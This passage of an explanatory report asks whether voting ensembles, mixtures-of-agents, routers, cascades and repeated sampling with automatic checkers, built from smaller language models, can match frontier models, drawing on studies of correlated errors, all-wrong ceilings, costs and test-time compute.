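# Can Combinations of Smaller AI Models Match Frontier Models?

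## What are ensembles, cascades and routers, and what counts as matching a frontier model?

A composite system is software that answers a question with two or more language models, or with many runs of one model, whereas an ordinary chatbot runs one model once. Developers build composites because several cheap models may together answer better than any of them alone, or because a cheap model can answer the easy questions and leave the hard ones to an expensive model. The models in a composite are called component models. This report compares composites with frontier models, which are the most capable single models available on a given date. According to the comparison in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading model on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic.

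Most composites follow one of four designs: the voting ensemble, the mixture-of-agents, the router and the cascade. A small arithmetic question can show how they differ. How many zeros does 100 factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100, end in? Each zero needs a factor of 5. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) contribute a second 5, so the answer is 24. It is easy to overlook the second 5s and answer 20.

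### One question through four systems

In a voting ensemble, every member answers the same question, usually at the same time, without seeing the others' work. Ordinary code, rather than another model, then counts the answers and returns the most common one. If three models answer 24, 20 and 24, the ensemble returns 24. The members can also be repeated runs of one model, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. If the correct answer is 24 but two of the three members answer 20, the ensemble returns 20 even though one member was right. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it works for numbers or multiple-choice letters but not for essays.

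A mixture-of-agents starts the same way, with several models (the proposers) each writing a full draft. The software then sends the question and all the drafts to an aggregator model, which writes a new answer as the final output. The aggregator may be one of the proposers or a stronger model. It need not follow the majority. If the lone draft with 24 shows sound working, the aggregator can adopt that answer over the two drafts with 20. It can also replace a correct draft with a wrong answer. Some versions add rounds, feeding each round's drafts to the next set of proposers.

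A router picks a model for each query before any model has answered. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines routing as a single decision that maps a query to one model from a pool. One system it describes, RouteLLM, chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. A predictor trained on human judgements of pairs of chatbot answers estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak one's. For the factorial question, the predictor can use only the wording. If its estimate clears a threshold, the question goes to the strong model; otherwise it goes to the weak one. Only the chosen model runs, and the router does not check its answer.

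A cascade runs models in sequence, starting with the cheapest. After a model answers, software scores the answer using either a separate verifier or the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. If the score is low, the software sends the question to a stronger model. The final answer comes from the first model whose answer passes, or from the last model in the sequence. A cascade can fail by accepting a wrong answer that scores well. It can also waste money by escalating a correct answer, because the developer then pays for both calls.

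Real systems mix these designs. BEST-Route, also in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, chooses which model to use for each question and how many answers to sample from it. A scoring model then picks the best answer.

Which models a system contains matters more than how they are connected. Many routers and cascades include a frontier model, so they can match its performance simply by calling it often enough. Their achievement, if any, is to do so at lower cost. When a vote among only weaker models matches a frontier model, the extra ability comes from combining them.

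### Why a mixture-of-experts is not a composite

The term "mixture-of-experts" describes the inside of a single trained model, though it sounds like a combination of several. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Kimi K3, from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, contains 896 "expert" sub-networks and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Each expert is a block of parameters that could not answer a question by itself. Moonshot trained the experts together with the rest of the network, including the mechanism that makes a new selection of experts for each token. The routers in Moslem and Kelleher's survey instead choose among independently trained models, and they run as separate software outside those models.

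The boundary between a combination and a single model is slightly less clear during training. Moonshot first trained nine teacher models for K3, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort. It then trained one model to reproduce what the nine had learned, a process called distillation. A user of K3 still runs a single network.

### What "smaller" means

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters in total, of which 104.2 billion are active for any one token. The amount of computation depends on the active count.

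Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for an earlier model, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the same figure. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer, roughly 2*N* operations for each token it reads or writes. Unlike training compute, it is used again for every answer. Voting and merging increase inference compute but don't change the components' training compute.

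A model with more parameters can take less compute to train. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. One is an ordinary network with 8.59 billion parameters, all active. The other is a mixture-of-experts with 32.14 billion parameters, of which 3.83 billion are active. By the rule of thumb, the mixture-of-experts took less than half the training compute, about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP against 5.4 × 10²³, despite having nearly four times the parameters.

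A newer model can also be more capable than an older one despite using less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as much. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. Better methods and data account for the improvement, which didn't involve combining models.

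This matters to law because some rules apply to individual models based on their training compute. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). If a developer could combine several models below that threshold, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP), to match a model well above it, the threshold would miss the capability it is meant to cover.

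Price is another measure, and a very large model can still be cheap to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its size as about 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. According to Inc. Russia, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, while Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1. K3.1 Pro is about two months newer than Fable 5.1, but it is only level with it in Raschka's comparison and a generation behind the leader in ability.

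A model with cheap tokens can still be hard to run at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a serving set-up of 64 or more accelerator chips for it. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip is 23 points below. A combination of models small enough for one chip starts with much weaker models than a combination of Kimi models does.

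### Three tests of a match

The easiest standard to meet is an equal score on one benchmark, but comparisons between single models show how little that can mean. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran open and closed models through a curated set of benchmarks for coding, research and office work. They write that Kimi K3 may score higher there than Claude Fable 5, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the tools Anthropic has built around its model, but mostly to the benchmarks, since a developer can train on exercises that closely imitate a public test. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Readers should be equally suspicious of a composite's score if its designer chose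 its members, prompts or thresholds with the benchmark in mind.

A stricter test requires the same score at the same cost. At the list prices above, five runs of K3.1 Pro cost as much as one run of Fable 5.1, if every run uses the same number of tokens. A mixture-of-agents uses up that budget faster than a vote, because the aggregator has to read the drafts. Suppose the question takes 500 tokens and each answer 2,000. One answer from Fable 5.1 then costs 10.5 cents. Three drafts from K3.1 Pro cost 6.3 cents and a K3.1 Pro aggregator adds 3.3 cents, for a total of 9.6 cents. A fourth draft raises the total to 12.1 cents, which is more than the Fable 5.1 answer costs.

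The condition that systems use equal numbers of tokens often isn't met. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* notes that Kimi K3 cost more to run than Fable on one word-puzzle benchmark. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, however, K3 came within 4 points of Fable 5 at 38% of the cost. Testers therefore have to measure each system's total cost per finished task instead of relying on list prices.

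The hardest test is matching a frontier model's reliability across many kinds of task, including long ones. This is the test that matters to anyone who wants to replace a frontier model outright. K3.1 Pro fails it, partly because Moonshot deliberately removed cybersecurity material from the training data. Moonshot reports coding scores close to those of the best closed models but says K3.1 Pro trails closed systems in cybersecurity.

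Task length is the other difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 separate cyber tasks and on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open model GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model released four months before it on the separate tasks. On the networks, the gap was about seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on few scenarios. AISI also cannot tell whether a failing model lacks the cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

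One reason to expect the gap between systems to widen on longer tasks is that errors compound. If a task has 32 steps that must all succeed, and their chances of success are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 72% of attempts, while a system at 97% completes 38%. On a short benchmark, the two would score almost the same. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so this calculation suggests only the direction of the effect, not its size.

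### Three baselines

A score for a composite means little until a tester sets it beside three others.

One baseline is the best member, the component with the highest average score when used alone. A vote among models can easily beat their average score and still lose to the strongest member, in which case the developer should use that model alone. The tester should choose the best member using questions that aren't in the final comparison, because otherwise the choice will depend partly on luck.

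Another standard of comparison is the current frontier model, identified by name and date. "Matches GPT-4" was a large claim in 2023 but a modest one by 2026, as the index scores above show.

The easiest baseline to leave out is a single model given the composite's whole inference budget. Suppose five different models vote and beat the best of them. The vote uses about five times the computation of a single answer. The best member could use the same amount by answering five times and voting over its answers, or by reasoning for longer. If it then does as well as the mixed group, the gain came from the extra computation and the variety of models added nothing. A claim to match a frontier model at equal cost needs the same baseline for the frontier model whenever the composite's budget covers more than one frontier answer.

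### The frontier moves

Open-weight models are the natural choice for building a combination without a frontier model, so the combination has to make up the gap between them and the frontier. Raschka measured this gap in days by taking the best open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it grew by a day each day after that because no stronger open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

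Other measures mostly give a longer lag than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, counting an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months. For cyber skills alone, Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures probably understate the lag, because laboratories may have stronger unreleased models and, according to Epoch, open models tend to do worse on private tests.

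In December 2026, a composite of the best open-weight models would have had to gain 31 points to match Claude Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, about as much as frontier models had gained in the previous three months. On cyber tasks, it would have had to make up roughly six months of progress. It would also have had to close these gaps before Anthropic or a rival released the next model.

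## When does a vote among several models beat the best of them?

Voting is the easiest of the four designs to build, and a theorem from 1785 suggests that it should work very well. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked how often a jury's majority would reach the right verdict. The basic form of his jury theorem assumes that all jurors are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that they err independently, so one juror's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under those conditions, a larger jury is always more reliable than a smaller one (if both have an odd number of members, to avoid ties), and a very large jury is almost never wrong.

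Take five models that each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The majority is right when at least three of them are. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

The sum is 0.837. The vote is right 83.7% of the time, almost 14 points more often than any of its members.

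The size of the majority also indicates how likely the vote is to be right. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*), where *p* is each member's accuracy and *q* is 1 − *p*. With five members that are each 70% accurate, a unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time, compared with 70% for a 3–2 vote.

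Now suppose that all five models fail together on 20% of questions, perhaps because they learned the same misconception from the same web pages. To keep an average of 70%, each must get 87.5% of the remaining questions right (0.7/0.8). If their errors on those questions are independent, the majority gets 98.4% of them right, which makes 78.7% of all questions. Every member is exactly as accurate as before, but the vote has lost five of its 14 points. Adding members no longer helps much either:

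| Number of models, each right 70% of the time | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, all fail together on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| 25 | 98.3% | just under 80% |

### The all-wrong rate sets a ceiling

The 80% limit in the last column is a case of a general rule. Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. A vote returns an answer that one of its members gave, so it is wrong on all of these questions, whatever weights it uses, and its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. The same ceiling applies to routers and cascades, which also return one member's answer. Only an oracle, a hypothetical selector that picks a right answer whenever a member gives one, is sure to reach it. A mixture-of-agents can in principle go higher, because its aggregator may write an answer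 that none of the proposers gave.

A vote can beat its best member by at most the share of questions that the best member gets wrong and some other member gets right. This share equals 1 − β minus the best member's accuracy, where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. β also gives a quick test of whether weaker models could match a frontier model. If the frontier model is right on 95% of questions and the weaker models all fail on the same 6%, no vote among them can match it, because the vote can be right on at most 94%.

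The bound is old, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits it to earlier work on combining classifiers. Chen's complaint is that developers measure something else, the average correlation between the errors of two models at a time. With three or more models, that average does not determine β. Consider two groups of three models, A, B and C, each answering four yes-or-no questions:

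| Question | Models that are wrong in the first group | Models that are wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model misses two of the four questions, and any two models have exactly one missed question in common. Independent errors would produce the same overlap (½ × ½ = ¼), so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet β is zero in the first group and 25% in the second.

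Majority voting reverses the order, with the first group getting one question right and the second getting three. A low β therefore means only that at least one model usually answers correctly. For the vote to be right, enough of the other models must also answer correctly.

### Chen's measurements on 67 models

Chen's study, a single-author preprint from June 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure β on current models. Chen collected answers from 67 chat models by 21 providers through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open-weight models. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), programming contests, and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science in multiple-choice form). Software graded the mathematics by matching final answers and the programs by running them against tests.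 The results below cover only questions that every model in the pool answered, and the pools differ in size.

| | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best member | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Oracle | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| All-wrong rate β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |

An oracle would therefore gain 10 to 15 points over the best member. Chen's pool already includes models that were at or near the frontier in June 2026. Removing them to leave only weaker models could not raise the ceiling and might lower it, because β cannot fall when a pool loses members.

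The perfect oracle score in science is less impressive than it looks, because an oracle gets credit for lucky guesses. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that they would all miss a given question would be below one in a million.

Chen checked this by removing the answer options from the same science questions and asking 18 models to write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. On the 79 questions with complete results, β rose from zero to 12.7%. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Because the subject was the same, the multiple-choice format had been hiding much of the shared failure. The size of the increase in β depends on the grading, since β is 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough and 24.1% if all five must approve.

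These rates are based on very few shared failures. All the models failed on 17 mathematics problems, five programming problems and ten free-response science questions. Chen's 95% confidence interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1% in mathematics, from 2.6% to 17.6% in code and from 6.2% to 22.0% in free-response science. Chen also left out the pure reasoning variants, so the best member probably scored lower than a model from the same companies could have.

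Errors in the test may also explain why every model gets some questions wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of over 12,000 questions, and found 160 that all 37 missed. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of these, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Chen guarded against this in the code test by keeping only problems whose published solution passed the grader.

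Voting did worse than the ceiling suggests. From a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 10 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on a mix of easier tests. In an unequal group, two weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right. Groups whose errors were less correlated seemed to do slightly better, but the trend could easily be due to chance.

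### Models choose the same wrong answers

A vote can fail even when several models answer correctly, if enough of the others choose the same wrong answer, as language models often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote scored 0.843. Four models beat it, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rarely failed for lack of a correct answer. It failed because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

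The 15 models average about 75%, and the vote did beat that average by nearly ten points. By Condorcet's theorem, it would have scored about 98% if the models' errors were independent, so the vote achieved less than half of the predicted gain.

The broadest evidence that models make the same mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs matched about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

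Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because exam writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. Part of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. Shared errors make a vote less accurate in either case.

Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate two models are, the more often their wrong answers match, even when the models come from different companies and have different architectures. A developer who replaces a committee's weak models with strong ones raises the average score but may lose some of the disagreement that makes a vote useful.

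### What an endless committee could achieve

With independent errors, a developer could make up for mediocre members by adding more of them. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated what happens when errors correlate. In their model, a hidden score determines whether a given model gets a given question wrong. One part of the score is common to all the models and can be read as the difficulty of the question. The rest is particular to each model. The latent correlation ρ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common part. As the number of models grows without limit, the error rate of even the best possible rule for combining their votes falls only to

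Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is the accuracy of each model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives the same limit for majority voting and measures the correlations that go into it. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no judgement: checking facts, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, if each member is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an infinitely large committee an accuracy of 86%. Some pairs were much less correlated than others, and across the measured range an infinite committee of these 80%-accurate members would still make between 21% and 90% of the errors that one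 member makes alone.

In this model β shrinks towards zero as the committee grows, because at least one member eventually gets even a hard question right. The ceiling rises towards 100%, while the vote stays at 86%. In real pools, every model is wrong on the same question more often than this kind of model predicts. When Chen fitted one to the correlations in the mathematics data, it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, but the observed rate was 5.2%. The prediction is exact for two models and gets worse as the pool grows. Chen says this is because some questions are too hard for every model, like the 20% of shared failures in the worked example, and pairwise correlations give such questions too little weight.

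Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same loss in a unit that is easier to picture, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the real panel. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Five models are equivalent to 2.0, and adding more similar models could never raise the number above 2.6.

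Unanimity is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct than the theorem implies. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed.

Kohli counts an answer as right if it matches the label that most of 100 human annotators chose. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so when the nine models disagree with the human majority, they may share a defensible reading rather than a mistake. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the nine models were again worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test in which the model must pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

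### Do weighted votes or different providers solve the problem?

One objection to a simple majority vote is that better models should get more votes. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, with fully independent errors. A simple majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best model alone.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves which weights are best when models' errors are independent given the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model with accuracy *x* should get the weight ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). It also proves that the weighted vote then beats every member, unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. In the example, the strong model gets 2.20 and each weak one 0.85. Two weak models together have only 1.69, so the weighted vote always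 matches the strong model's answer. Adding a third weak model raises their total to 2.54, which lets the three overrule the strong model when they all disagree with it, and accuracy rises to 91.0%.

So the developer pays for three extra models to gain one percentage point of accuracy, and that gain could easily disappear. If errors are independent, the three weak models are all wrong on 2.7% of the questions that the strong one gets right. If the true figure were 4%, with everything else unchanged, overruling the strong model would do more harm than good.

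Ai and colleagues extend their theory to correlated errors and report that their methods consistently beat simple majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a maternal health dataset. That is a lower standard than beating the best member, so Kohli's experiment is more informative here because it compared votes with the best single model. On the main set of sentence pairs, the best model scored 71.8%, a simple majority 72.0%, and a vote weighted by each model's accuracy 72.2%. Independent voters would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, the best model beat both votes by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

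Across all four datasets, stable methods recovered at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose models make independent errors. A rule that used the measured correlations recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset. Reweighting the votes helps little if the models make the same mistakes.

The other suggestion is to use models from different companies. Kohli also tested this, by keeping only the best model from each of the seven families. The panel was then equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, down from 2.2. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (about 0.44) than between models from different families (about 0.39), and the three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

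Kim and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. When two models came from the same company, their wrong answers matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. But on Helm, a one-standard-deviation rise in the accuracy of one of the two models went with a 5.5-point rise in how often their wrong answers matched. Using models from several companies helps a little, but choosing only their best models can cancel the benefit.

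Manrique and colleagues also found that the models they tested grouped by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This evidence is weaker because they counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and two models that are both right nearly 90% of the time must agree on most questions.

A more promising approach is to choose models by their measured errors rather than by brand. Turkmen and colleagues add models one at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers add the most information about the right answer, given the models already chosen. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, this beat choosing the most accurate models for the same number of calls. The method requires a set of questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will face.

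Strong models may also differ little from one another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member panel of its five best small models on judging whether an answer is correct. The best of the ten panels scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single model, and needed three times as many model runs.

### Where voting does pay

To avoid these failures, the models in a vote should be about equally accurate, so that weak ones don't outvote a strong one, and they should make mistakes on different questions. When they do get the same question wrong, their wrong answers should at least differ.

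In Chen's tests on MMLU-Pro, combining three different models of similar accuracy had a small advantage over combining three answers from the best one, averaging 2.7 points, though the advantage was not statistically significant in mathematics. Both methods used the same number of answers, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Repeated runs of one model tend to repeat its mistakes. In Li and Hai's tests, three runs of the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote among them barely reduced losses.

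A vote is also a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. In the Colombian law test, it beat 11 of its 15 member models, so a lawyer picking a model at random would probably have done better with the vote. A lawyer with a few dozen questions and their known answers could have done better still by testing the models and using one that scored near the top.

Voting can also make answers more stable, which is a separate benefit from accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of the members keep giving the right answer when the input changes slightly, the vote does too, regardless of the other members. In its experiments, the errors of mixed committees were uncorrelated enough for voting to work in practice. This is consistent with the poor accuracy results, because a committee can be more stable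 than its typical member but less accurate than its best one.

Finally, a vote doesn't have to be decided by a majority. A company that screens code for faults may lose far more by accepting a bad program than by rejecting a good one, so it could require six approvals out of seven. Li and Hai set such thresholds based on the loss from each kind of error, using half of their questions to choose the rule and the other half to test it. This cut the expected loss by 16% compared with majority voting. More than four fifths of the reduction came from taking the losses from each kind of error into account, and the rest from modelling how the errors correlate.

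## How far can many attempts and an automatic checker lift a weaker model?

When only one run finds the right answer, a vote discards it, but an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, can identify it. A composite with a checker can therefore use a single model. Software runs the model repeatedly on the same question, checks each answer and returns the first one that passes, a method researchers call repeated sampling.

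If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that is right 5% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts. A model's coverage is the share of questions for which at least one attempt is right. It is the same quantity as 1 − β in the previous section, except that the answers come from repeated runs of one model instead of from different models.

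Coverage is useful only if the checker can find the right answer. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 1.9% chance (0.95 × 0.02) of being wrong and passing, so the first accepted answer is right about 72% of the time (5/6.9). Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't raise the 72%.

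Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of returning a right answer within *k* attempts is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*).

In the example, this comes to 70% after 50 attempts and never exceeds 72%.

The same checker does little harm to a model that is usually right. At *p* = 50%, the first accepted answer is right 98% of the time. At *p* = 1%, it is right only 34% of the time, so the checker is least reliable on the questions where a weak model needs many attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a checker that passes 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school arithmetic. With many attempts, the model scored only one or two points lower with the flawed checker than with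 a perfect one, because most of those questions are easy for it.

Real questions also differ in difficulty, so the first formula is too optimistic when *p* is an average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, solves 27% of competition mathematics problems per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the actual coverage at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

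### What thousands of attempts can find

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts help a weaker model by running DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts per bug, at least one succeeded for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%.

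In the 56% result, a bug counts as fixed if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, so the same tests are used to select the answer and to grade it. A programmer facing a new bug usually has no such tests. The benchmark's tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the bugs, where the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Removing those bugs made little difference to the results.

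Brown and colleagues also tried competition mathematics, where they had no checker to pick out the right answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. To choose among the answers, they tried majority voting and a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. The remaining 57-point gap was mostly questions for which the model had produced a right answer, but too rarely to win a vote, and the reward model hadn't scored it highest.

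Brown and colleagues tested whether the rare right answers were lucky guesses, which no checker should be expected to recognise. They read the working behind 105 correct answers to easier word problems. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them, even when the model seldom solved the problem.

A newer small model gains less from extra attempts because it starts much higher. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 software tasks. The model solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0%. Doubling to 16 attempts raised this coverage only to 79.2%. In the 2024 results, coverage kept rising for hundreds or thousands of attempts, whereas here it almost stopped rising after eight. More attempts might still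 solve a few of the remaining tasks, but at this rate each extra solution would be very expensive.

### More attempts or a bigger model?

A developer with a fixed amount of computation could train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these options using Google's PaLM 2-S* and a model with about 14 times as many parameters. They trained the smaller model to revise its answers and a separate scorer to judge each step of a solution. The larger model gave one answer per question.

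How much extra work the smaller model can afford depends on how heavily people will use it. Let *M* be the ratio of the models' sizes and *R* the number of tokens written in use divided by the number read in training. Using the rules of thumb from the first section (6*ND* for training and 2*N* per token for use), the smaller model can spend

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times its normal inference compute before the totals match. With *M* = 14, that is about 258 times at *R* = 0.16, but only 16 times at *R* = 22. A lightly used small model can try hundreds of times per question for the price of training the larger one. For a popular product, most of that allowance disappears.

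The smaller model did better on easy and medium questions when usage was light. The larger one usually did better on hard questions or under heavy use, and extra attempts barely helped on the hardest questions. The comparison slightly favors the smaller model, because Snell and colleagues chose its strategy by question difficulty but didn't count the compute used to measure that difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question.

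Small models did even better in later work on mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 problems. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two leading reasoning models of the time. These results are striking, but they come from a narrow kind of task, with short answers and scorers trained for mathematics. The best method also depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and likewise found no method that was always best.

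On longer practical tasks, the pattern in 2026 resembles the one Snell and colleagues found. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on command-line tasks such as configuring a server or repairing code. On an easier set of tasks, Tmax-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, completed 55.1% in one attempt and 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, completed 72.8% in one attempt. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B completed 61.8% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts, about the same as the 62.3% GLM-5.2 completed in one.

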